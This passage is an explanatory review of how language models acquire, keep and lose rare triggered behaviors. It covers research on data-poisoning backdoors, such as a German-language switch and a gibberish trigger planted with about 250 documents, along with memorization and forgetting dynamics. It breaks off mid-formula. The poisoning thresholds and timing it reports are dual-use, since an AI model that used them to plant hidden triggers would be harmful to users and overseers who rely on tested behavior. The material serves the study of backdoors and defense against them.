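# How Language Models Learn, Keep and Lose Rare Triggered Behaviors: Evidence from Individual Training Examples

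## Background: following single examples and triggered behaviors through training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Most of a model's behaviors appear across a wide range of inputs, but some appear only when a particular cue is present, such as a string, a name, a date or a kind of context. This is called a trigger-conditioned behavior, and the cue is its trigger. If someone planted the behavior, usually through the training data, it is called a backdoor. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so a model can pass them and still have a backdoor.

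Most research on backdoors compares a finished model with its training data. An older line of work tracks individual training examples, recording when a network first gets each one right and whether it later gets it wrong. Combining the two approaches could explain how a model learns a rare behavior and how later training affects that behavior. Few experiments have done this in a large model, and much of the relevant evidence comes from image classifiers, text classifiers and small language models.

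### The training cycle and its stages

In each training step, a program draws a batch of examples, and the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position in every text. The loss measures how badly these predictions fit the text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss on a whole example is the average over its tokens. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly in a direction that should lower the loss.

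A model uses the same parameters for every example, so a training step that lowers the loss on one batch also slightly changes the predictions on everything else. Those predictions can get better or worse, which is how a model can forget an example it had already learned. To observe this forgetting, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training. They can load an old checkpoint and compute the model's loss on any text at that point in training. The series of these losses for one example is its loss trajectory.

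Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of models whose data and intermediate checkpoints are public. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and factual questions, and then a stage on long documents (50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size). The result is a base model, which continues text competently but is awkward to use as an assistant.

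Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. In preference training, the data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and each update raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of imitating given text. A program or another model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring responses more probable. Safety fine-tuning is training by imitation or reward that aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. It takes place within these stages.

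Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, follow the same order with a 16-billion-parameter model and release one checkpoint for each of six stages. This order is conventional, but not all developers follow it. Among the open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference training, and one version of OLMo 3 went from the base model straight to reinforcement learning. So a finding about how post-training affects a backdoor may depend on which kinds of post-training a developer ran and in what order.

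Checkpoint spacing also matters, because anything a model learns and loses again between two saves leaves no direct record. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through its later training stages and saved the parameters every 1,000 updates in midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, every 500 in preference training and every 200 in reinforcement learning.

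### A model that switches to German

A harmless backdoor is enough to show how researchers measure one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, took a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open family of language models, in its version with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed pretraining with some poisoned examples in the mix, that is, examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behavior. Afterwards the model continued English text in English, as before, unless a fixed phrase appeared. Then it switched to German. (In other experiments in the same paper a few hundred poisoned documents sufficed to plant a backdoor.)

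The outcome is measured with three percentages. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model shows the planted behavior, here the switch to German. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model still shows it. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a look-alike of the trigger, such as a similar phrase, on which the model behaves normally. These look-alike prompts form a third set, separate from the other two.

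Suppose a model switches to German on 95 of 100 prompts with the trigger phrase, 1 of 100 ordinary prompts and 60 of 100 prompts with a look-alike phrase. Its attack success rate is 95%, its false trigger rate is 1% and its near-trigger accuracy is 40%. Only the near-trigger accuracy shows that the model has learned to switch to German for something broader than the phrase, perhaps for any odd string in that position.

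The names of these measures vary between papers, which can mislead readers. Souly and colleagues report "clean accuracy", the share of generations without the trigger that stay in English, so the false trigger rate is 100% minus that figure. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the same term means the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which is about 88%. The other 12% are wrong answers of every kind, so they should not be read as false alarms of the backdoor. *MuTRAP* (2025), which studies robots that plan tasks with a language model, reports a "false trigger rate" but measures it on prompts in which another word replaces the trigger, which is closer to a test with look-alikes.

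### Counting what a network forgets

All three percentages describe a model at one moment and average over many prompts. The practice of tracking single examples through training comes from image classification. By 2018 researchers knew that a network that learns one task and then another tends to lose the first, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) asked in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* whether something similar happens within a single task, where each batch acts as a small task of its own.

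They score example *i* at each point in training, giving it 1 if the network classifies it correctly and 0 if it does not. A forgetting event is a drop from 1 to 0 between two consecutive points, and a learning event is a rise from 0 to 1. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never misclassifies it afterwards, so an example that the network never learns does not count.

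Take an example that a researcher scores at six checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| Event | | learned | | forgotten | learned again | |

Suppose a network gets an example wrong at checkpoint 1, right at checkpoints 2 and 3, wrong at checkpoint 4 and right at checkpoint 5. It first learned the example by checkpoint 2 and forgot it once, between checkpoints 3 and 4. If the researcher had saved only checkpoints 1, 3 and 5, the network would seem to have first learned the example by checkpoint 3 and never forgotten it. Infrequent checkpoints can therefore miss forgetting. Toneva and colleagues' counts of forgetting events are lower bounds for the same reason. They scored each image only when it appeared in a training batch, because scoring every image after every update would have taken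 too much computation.

Toneva and colleagues found that images differed widely in how often they were forgotten. Across five training runs with different random seeds, 91.7% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were unforgettable in every run, compared with only 31.3% in CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs. These differences were stable across runs and networks. The number of forgetting events per image correlated at 0.89 on average between runs, and largely the same images were unforgettable for a simpler network as for a deeper one. Chance explains little of this, since no image was forgotten more than twice when the experimenters replaced the real updates with shuffled ones. The unforgettable images were also largely unnecessary for training. A classifier trained from scratch without the 30% of CIFAR-10 images with the fewest forgetting events was about as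 accurate as the original, whereas removing images at random quickly reduced accuracy.

In a side experiment more relevant to poisoned data, Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels. These images were forgotten most often, and none of them was unforgettable. Random labels follow no pattern, so the network can only fit them one at a time. Poisoned examples may not be forgotten as often, because they share a trigger that perfectly predicts the odd behavior. Correctly labeled images with unusual features also had high forgetting counts, so frequent forgetting is at best a sign that an example is atypical.

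The proportions also change for text. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) counted forgetting events while text classifiers learned to mark names of people, places and organizations in news sentences. Of the examples it learned, a bi-LSTM, an older kind of network without large-scale pretraining, forgot about 78% at least once. BERT, a pretrained language model with a classification layer on top, forgot 3%, and the same architecture without pretraining forgot about 10%. Forgetting evidently depends on the network's architecture and pretraining as well as on the data, so any number from a small classifier calls for caution.

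### What replaces right and wrong in a language model

A classifier gives one label per example, which is either right or wrong, but a language model makes hundreds of predictions for one passage, so researchers have to decide what counts as having learned it. They can avoid that decision by tracking the loss on the passage throughout training. Under the strict definition of memorization, a training sequence counts as memorized only if the model, given the first 32 tokens and always picking the most probable next token, reproduces the following 32 exactly.

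A sequence passes the exact test for memorization only if every token is correct, which makes the test late to detect memorization and somewhat brittle. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked sequences that Pythia models can recite, including some that are rare in the training data. In the 1-billion-parameter model, most of the individual tokens were already correct well before many of the sequences passed the test. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce the result for 10 to 20% of the sequences that earlier work had listed as memorized, and they suspect small numerical differences between computers.

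A looser test can count too much as memorized. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) tracked memorization and forgetting during language model training, and counted a context as memorized if the model's top guess for the next token was correct. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that this is just accuracy. The objection is fair, because a model can complete "the capital of France is" without having memorized any particular page.

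Loss trajectories show that a model learned or lost an example, and gradient alignment helps explain why. Training on an example moves the parameters in a direction that lowers its loss, and the alignment of two examples is the cosine of the angle between their directions. When the cosine is near 1, a step on one example also lowers the loss on the other. When it is near 0, the step has little effect on the other example, and when it is negative, the step raises the other's loss. Eichin and colleagues write the effect of an update on a sequence's loss as minus the product of the loss's sensitivity to parameter changes, the size of the update, and the cosine between the update and the direction that lowers the sequence's loss. Even a large update can therefore leave that loss unchanged if it is at right angles to this direction.

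Test questions can be used to measure forgetting over a whole stage of post-training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) gave large language models the same multiple-choice questions before and after a stage, and counted separately the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Average accuracy shows only the net change. In the notation of *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), if a model gains G correct answers and loses L out of N, its accuracy changes by 100(G − L)/N points, so 80 gained and 80 lost out of 1,000 gives a change of zero. Some of these changes are due to luck. A model that guessed at random on two-option questions both times would be expected to show 25% "forgetting", and Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect. They also caution that a lost answer need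 not mean lost knowledge, because the model may only have stopped producing the answer under that kind of prompt. Similarly, a backdoor may remain in a model after its attack success rate has dropped.

### Memorizing an example and acquiring its rule

In the German case, a poisoned example consists of some English text, the trigger phrase, and then a German passage. Training on it can teach the model to recite that passage. It can also teach the model a rule, to write German after the trigger phrase whatever the preceding text is about, but learning one doesn't guarantee learning the other. Researchers test recitation on the training example itself. They can test the rule only on new prompts that contain the trigger, and the attack success rate measures how often the model follows it there.

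Tänzer and colleagues found evidence that BERT, used as a text classifier, can memorize training examples without learning a general rule. Memorizing here means giving the right label to a training sentence. They cut their data until only 5 to 95 sentences contained a place name. As that number shrank, BERT's scores on those training sentences held up but its scores on new sentences fell, and it needed at least 25 examples to begin recognizing place names in new text. BERT also learned random labels, which follow no rule, late in training by going over the same sentences repeatedly.

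In the reverse case, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, generated some of these lists (the poisoned ones), and only their prompts contained a certain name. After a single pass, in which no poisoned example appeared twice, the model answered in German to 84% of new prompts containing the name. It cannot have been reciting, since the training data contained no German words. Many passes over the poisoned lists alone produced no German. The clean lists served as contrast examples that resembled the poisoned ones in task and format but lacked the name and the German source.

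Formal definitions of memorization do not settle whether a backdoor counts as memorization or generalization. Wei and colleagues describe one that compares a model's chance of getting an example right when it was trained on that example with its chance when only that example was left out. If hundreds of poisoned examples share a trigger, removing one would hardly matter, so each could score near zero even though the backdoor works perfectly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate information about a specific dataset, which they count as unintended memorization, from information about the process that generates the data, which they count as generalization. A backdoor fits neither category well. It applies to prompts the model has never seen, as a generalization should, but it exists only because somebody tampered with one particular dataset.

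## How language models memorize and forget rare examples

A model may see a poisoned example only once, or a few dozen times, among billions of other texts. How much of the example it retains at the end of training depends largely on the training steps it takes on those other texts. A short formula gives the effect of one small step.

### How a step on one example changes the loss on another

Suppose a model takes one step of plain gradient descent on an example z. The step changes the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The loss on any other example x then changes by about

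Δℓ(x) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(z).

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum has the same sign as the gradient alignment of the two examples.

Take a model with only two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and an example x whose gradient is (2, 1). Three possible training examples would affect x as follows:

| Gradient of z | Inner product with (2, 1) | Change in the loss on x | Effect on x |
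|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | −0.03 | helpful |
| (−2, 1) | −4 + 1 = −3 | +0.03 | harmful |
| (−10, 20) | −20 + 20 = 0 | 0 | none |

The last gradient is by far the longest, but it is orthogonal (at right angles) to the gradient of x, so its step does not change the loss on x. A step on x itself has an inner product of 5 and lowers the loss by 0.05. If the model sees x once and each later step raises the loss on x by 0.0005 on average, a hundred steps undo that reduction. If the later steps' effects on the loss cancel out, the reduction lasts. The same arithmetic applies to a backdoor during later clean training, but it is only a rough guide over many steps because the gradients change as the parameters change.

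### Why frequent sequences need repetition and some rare ones do not

Language models usually train with the AdamW optimizer, which complicates the formula because it divides each parameter's gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient, adds momentum from earlier steps, and shrinks every parameter slightly at each step (weight decay). Eichin and colleagues derived a version of the formula that is exact for AdamW. They average the gradient of x along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones, and split the update into one part for each sequence in the batch, one for momentum and one for weight decay. The change in loss from each part is minus the product of the three factors described earlier (sensitivity, update size and alignment). Because AdamW divides by recent gradient size, a sequence has a strong influence when its gradient is large compared with recent gradients.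 A text that relies on seldom-used parameters can therefore have more influence than its raw gradient would suggest.

Eichin and colleagues applied this to six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The figures below are for the 1-billion-parameter model. For each model, they drew four groups of 32 sequences. The final model could reproduce two of the groups word for word. One contained "recited" sequences, which occur more than five times in the training data, and the other contained "recollected" sequences, which occur at most five times. The other two groups were controls, which covered the same range of frequencies but which the final model could not reproduce. They left out code and sequences that repeat themselves, since a model can often continue those without having memorized them.

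The average loss on the recited sequences separated from that of the controls by about step 256, and the loss on the recollected sequences did so by about step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences, almost double the share in the controls. The model's score on a basic grammar test first plateaued at around the same time. Memorization in these models therefore developed alongside general competence in English, or even ahead of it.

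The groups differed in how well each sequence's gradient aligned with the update that the sequence produced. Under plain gradient descent this self-alignment would be close to 1, but AdamW's rescaling turns the update away from the gradient. For most of training, self-alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. An update of a given size therefore lowered the loss more on a memorized sequence than on a control with equal sensitivity.

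The rest of the training data affected frequent and rare sequences differently. It helped the recited sequences up to step 128, but from step 256 onward its alignment with them was negative and became more so until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against them. For the recollected sequences and the controls, alignment with the other data stayed near zero for most of training. Eichin and colleagues conclude that ordinary training keeps overwriting stored information about the recited sequences, mostly in the lowest layers, so the model needs further copies to restore it. The recollected sequences are nearly orthogonal to the other updates and don't need to be restored.

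Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If a sequence recurs and each repeat lowers its loss, the loss can level off only if other updates raise it in between. If a sequence does not recur and its loss stays low, the effects of other updates must roughly cancel. Selection also contributes, because the recollected group contains only rare sequences that the final model could recite, which excludes any that later training had overwritten. Orthogonality alone does not make a rare sequence memorable, since the unmemorized controls were also near zero. Among rare sequences, the memorized ones had higher self-alignment.

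The measurements also have limits. Each group had only 32 sequences, and the updates were simulated. Eichin and colleagues inserted each sequence into a batch at each saved checkpoint and calculated what one more occurrence would do, without looking up when the sequence had really occurred in training. Because Pythia's developers did not release the optimizer's internal state, the simulation also left out momentum and used a rescaling estimated from a separate sample of texts.

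Two checks suggest that the three factors are really linked to memorization. In the first, a linear classifier at step 10,000 could tell memorized sequences from controls with 84.4% accuracy from the loss alone, and with 90.6% when it also had the factors (guessing would give 50%). The gain was larger in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, from 77.3% to 88.3%. In the second, Eichin and colleagues set to zero the parameters that had contributed most to memorization. Removing about one parameter in 5,000 stopped nearly all the recitation in the 1-billion-parameter model, even when they chose the parameters from calculations up to step 2,000, and did little harm to the model's performance on ordinary text. They removed parameters only after training, so the result does not show how to prevent memorization.

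A much larger sample shows the same early start but less stability. Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, applied the strict test to 1.2 million sequences at 112 checkpoints of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The final model had memorized 26,423 sequences, half of which first passed the test within the first 6% of training. Only 1,127 passed at every checkpoint after the untrained one. Most of the others went in and out of memory, commonly 15 to 20 times. Some of these changes must come from the brittleness of the test, but Leybzon and Kervadec found that even sequences the model had clearly lost could return. They removed duplicates from their sample but not from the training data, so the model may have relearned some of these sequences from further copies.

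### How fast sequences fade after the last exposure

To measure forgetting accurately, researchers need to know when a model last saw an example. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) inserted artificial examples at a chosen point, continued training without them, and repeatedly tested whether an attacker could still detect them. For speech and language models they used canaries, which are made-up secrets drawn from a large set of possibilities. They ranked all possible secrets by the model's loss and computed the exposure of the real one, which is log₂(number of possible secrets ÷ rank of the real one). Guessing gives an exposure of about 1, and each extra point halves the number of candidates an attacker would have to try.

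In a speech recognition model, the exposure of canaries that had each appeared 20 times fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps of their removal, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, their exposure was about 2. In a language model with 110 million parameters, random-token canaries reached an exposure of only about 2 and fell back to the level of guessing within 10,000 steps, even when the batch had contained many copies. An image classifier forgot more slowly. When the training batch contained ten copies of each inserted image, the attack's precision took roughly 20,000 steps to fall below 70%. For images inserted once, it was already below 70% after 200 steps. Images that were hard for the classifier also took longer to forget than easy ones.

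These curves show what an attacker can detect, which is less than the parameters retain. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the exact order of the training data, which let it rerun training with and without the example. The attack on a small image classifier then stayed 97% accurate long after the example's last appearance. Their explanation is that randomness in the later data hides the trace. They proved a version of this for a very simple task, estimating an average by gradient descent. In that task, the upper bound on how well anyone can tell which of two examples came first shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k further steps, and it is looser for unusual examples.

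Other measurements suggest that forgetting levels off before it is complete. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala and colleagues trained a language model once on a held-out batch and then resumed normal training. The share of the batch's tokens that the model guessed correctly fell quickly, then flattened at a level they call the forgetting baseline. Repeating the batch several times in a row raised the baseline by about a percentage point, while spacing the repetitions out made almost no difference. This test is looser because it also counts tokens the model could guess without having memorized them, which accounts for some of the baseline and some of its rise with model size. Jagielski and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each canary's loss with its loss in models that had never seen it.

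### Whether larger models memorize faster

Tirumala and colleagues compared models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters and concluded that larger models memorize faster and forget less. The larger models needed fewer passes over the data before their top guess was right for 90% of the training tokens. This held at a fixed learning rate, and overfitting could not fully explain it. Among models that fill in blanks instead of continuing text, however, smaller ones memorized faster at first on a small dataset. Eichin and colleagues also find that larger models forget less, and that overwriting by other data and by weight decay is weaker in them. But they report that their results contradict the claim that larger models memorize faster.

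The two groups measured different things. On Tirumala and colleagues' looser test, a larger model could reach 90% sooner partly because it predicts text better in general. Eichin and colleagues used the strict test on sequences that each model would eventually memorize, so the sequences differed between model sizes. Their 64 memorized sequences per model are also a small sample for comparing speeds. Whether larger models memorize text word for word faster remains open. For single facts, there is evidence that a larger model gains more from each exposure.

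### How models gain and lose facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining from checkpoints of OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented people and institutions. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, as identical copies or paraphrases. At every step, the researchers recorded the log probability of short phrases that a model could complete only if it had learned the passage. Some tests repeated the original sentence, some reworded it, and some required combining several sentences.

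The log probability jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one, so a model learns a fact by accumulating small gains faster than it loses them. The gains were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but no larger in checkpoints trained on more data.

To describe the loss, Chang and colleagues calculate the fraction of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

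R(t) = (log probability at t − log probability before the first exposure) ÷ (log probability at the peak − log probability before the first exposure).

If a phrase's log probability starts at −8, peaks at −5 and later stands at −6.5, half the gain remains. They found that R falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t, so the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Since R is based on log probabilities, the probability itself falls as a power of t, which is why this is called power-law forgetting. Most of the loss comes soon after the exposure, but some of the gain can persist for a long time.

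The slope of the line depended on whether the passages were repeated as identical copies or as paraphrases. In the checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, the decay constant for the original sentences was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Copies produced a larger immediate gain, but it faded faster, and both versions ended at a similar level after 2,000 steps. In the latest checkpoint, the advantage of paraphrases was smaller, and it reversed for the tests that combined sentences. Poisoned examples that share a trigger but differ in the rest of their text are more like the paraphrases than the copies.

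A repeated example can lose a larger fraction of its gain than an unrepeated one and still take longer to disappear, because it starts from a higher level of detectability. This is consistent with the finding of Jagielski and colleagues that repeated examples last longer, since they measured how long an example takes to fall to a given level of detectability.

When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure produced a larger gain, presumably because one passage makes up more of a small batch. But the gain also decayed faster. Extending the fitted lines beyond the measured range, it would reach zero dozens of times sooner, counted in training tokens. They infer a learnability threshold, meaning that the model never learns a fact if the interval between its appearances is longer than the gain takes to vanish. The threshold depends on that extrapolation and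 on the assumption that nothing else in the training data supports the fact.

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, models gradually forgot the facts while training on mostly unrelated web text. Forgetting can be much more abrupt when the new data closely resemble the old. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, with 44 million non-embedding parameters, on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the researchers tested the model with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person. The model first learned which values were common overall. Its loss then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before it learned who had which attributes.

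Fine-tuning the finished model on new people made its recall of the old ones collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing the old biographies back in restored some of the lost recall but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this collapse.

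Zucchet and colleagues traced the damage mainly to the model's feed-forward layers, which store associations between names and attributes. The attention patterns, which route information from the name to where the model needs it, remained stable. A toy network without attention reproduced the main effects. They also found that a model with stored facts makes confident wrong predictions about people it has never seen, and that correcting this takes many training steps, during which its recall of the old facts worsens. In terms of the formula, the new biographies probably produce large gradients in the same parameters that hold the old facts. The effect of later training on a rare example therefore depends on the content of that training as well as its length, although a 44-million-parameter model trained only on biographies can exaggerate the effect.

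### Memories that seem lost and come back

Text that a model stops reciting may still be stored in its parameters, like the answers it loses in post-training. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed sequences that occurred once, early in the training of two open models, Pythia (1 billion parameters) and Amber (7 billion). They kept only complex text that a compression program could not shrink much. They then gave the model 32 tokens from a sequence and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the original text.

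Over the following checkpoints, this distance rose and fell with no overall trend. Some sequences that were more than 50 edits away at step 10,000 came within 10 edits during the next 10,000 steps, apparently without appearing in training again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories and suggest that later training acts on stored sequences like random noise, which can hide or reveal them.

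To test this, they added a little random noise to every parameter of the step-10,000 model, repeated this 200 times and kept the version that came closest to the original text. This recovered many of the latent sequences, but not sequences that the model had seen without memorizing or had not yet seen, so picking the best of 200 attempts cannot by itself explain the result. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model did not recover the latent sequences. They also had much lower loss than the others, so the loss can show that a sequence is memorized even when the model fails the recitation test.

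The model may have seen this text again. Duan and colleagues reran the analysis without sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another training text. But the two examples they print, an automatic notice from a chat channel and a website disclaimer, are kinds of text that recur with small changes, so near-copies could have passed the filter and refreshed the memory. The flat trend is easier to reconcile with the forgetting curves, because the Pythia checkpoints were 3,000 steps apart and Chang and colleagues saw most of the decay within fewer steps of an exposure.

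Related text can bring a memory back. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on encyclopedia passages. They had inserted real email addresses into the passages, each only once. At every checkpoint they prompted the model 25,000 times with unrelated snippets of web text and searched the output for those addresses. Some addresses were missing from the output at the checkpoint after the model trained on them but appeared at a later one. They call this assisted memorization.

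They found 177 such addresses and retrained each affected stretch without the text that overlapped with the names in them. All but 10 of the addresses disappeared from the output. The formula can explain this, because a text that contains the same first name should have a gradient that partly aligns with that of the address. But the overlap may not account for the whole effect. In a separate test with four addresses, models retrained on entirely fresh data output them in only about 36% of trials, so many of the 177 might have disappeared after any change of data. Still, 94% of them disappeared, which is more than the roughly 64% that test would suggest. For poisoned examples, this means that failing to extract them from one checkpoint does not show that the model has retained nothing from them.

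### Rules that emerge and then collapse

A model can also lose a general rule during pretraining while examples of the rule are still in the data. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, document this in an 11.5-million-parameter language model. They gave it openings such as "Sue cried because" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "she" or "he" as the next word. "He" was more common overall in their web text, so the model had to use the name to predict "she" correctly. By step 925 it was right on 94% of new items of this kind. By step 3,500 it was right on almost none, although it still answered correctly for boys' names. The change was not visible in the overall loss curve.

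Li and Sreedhar argue that the model retained the construction, but a competing habit of using the more common pronoun overrode the rule. They tracked the log probability of "she" minus that of "he" after girls' names. In the two runs where this measure was reliable, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse. A nonsense trigger that never occurs in clean text would have no such direct competitor, so the result does not apply to every backdoor.

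Whether the rule survived seems to have depended on how often the training text supported it. The rule lasted in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with many clear examples, and in none of the runs on web text. Since the two corpora differ in many ways, Li and Sreedhar also edited the stories. When they changed every "she" that followed a girl's name to "he", all three runs lost the rule. They then tested the choice between "a" and "an" by replacing a growing share of the correct uses of "an". Final accuracy fell from 96% to 67%, 49%, 29%, 13% and then zero, while unrelated grammatical skills stayed intact.

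Li and Sreedhar trained new models on web text with added documents that supported the rule by using "she" after girls' names, at up to three times the density that had been enough in the stories. No run kept the rule and also passed the control tests. They then moved all the added documents to before the point in training where the rule usually collapsed. One run reached perfect accuracy while the documents lasted but lost it once they stopped. However, the added documents used different names from the test, so a model could have learned the pronouns for those names without extending the rule to others. The experiment shows that this kind of support did not produce a lasting general rule, but it does not show that a lost rule cannot return.

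The collapse also appears in public models, but only in small ones. Li and Sreedhar ran the same test on saved checkpoints of OLMo with 1 billion parameters and five sizes of Pythia from 70 million to 1.4 billion. Every model learned the rule early, and the smallest lost it most completely, but the collapse did not appear in models with 410 million or more parameters. Li and Sreedhar did not edit the training data of any of these larger models. They also could not predict how much support a rule needs. Their two preregistered predictions about how outcomes would vary with the ratio of supporting to competing evidence both failed, partly because their counting method missed many of the relevant cases in web text.

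## How many poisoned examples it takes

Developers train larger models on more data, so a fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller share of a larger model's training data. In early experiments on poisoned pretraining data, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, an attacker needs ten times as much poisoned text for a model with ten times as much training data. If an attack's success instead depends on the number of poisoned examples, the attacker doesn't need more of them when developers add clean data.

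### Gibberish from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that makes the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. In each of these eight setups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models with different random seeds for each number of documents, for a total of 72.

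The planted behavior was to write gibberish after a trigger string. This can be measured in a base model, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as an even choice among 50. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

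The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. This was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the 13-billion-parameter model's. The backdoor worked in both models, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one. Fewer than 250 documents might be enough, because Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250.

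### When the backdoor appears

The timing of the backdoor gives more detail than the final result. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly, every model had seen about the same number of them at, say, the halfway point of training, while the larger models had seen far more clean text. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the experiments with two British research institutes, describes when the perplexity curves began to rise. For the runs with 250 documents, this gives roughly the following numbers:

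| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Poisoned documents seen when gibberish began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140–150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140–150 |

The smallest model acquired the backdoor last, and its backdoor was the weakest at the end of training. If the share of poisoned documents decided the outcome, that model should have acquired it first. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for all four model sizes began to rise after about 100 to 125 of them and then largely overlapped. The runs with only 100 may have failed because they ended at about the point where these curves began to rise.

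The models in the table differ in both size and amount of clean data. The runs with half and double the usual data separate the effects of the two. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it trained on. The 2-billion-parameter model began after about 100 to 200. These runs are the most direct evidence from pretraining that extra clean data makes little difference, but they cover only a fourfold range of clean data.

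### Whether separate training steps matter

Souly and colleagues also examined whether the distribution of poisoned examples among batches matters when planting the German backdoor in a Pythia model. They varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth).

When Souly and colleagues kept the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch fixed, the model needed about the same number of poisoned examples however many clean batches came in between. When they raised that share, the model needed slightly fewer steps on poisoned batches but more poisoned examples in total, because each batch contained more. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and they leave this for further study.

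Simple gradient descent would not predict this result. A batch's gradient is the average of the gradients of its examples. If k of the B examples in a batch are poisoned and their average gradient is g, they move the parameters by

−η(k/B)g.

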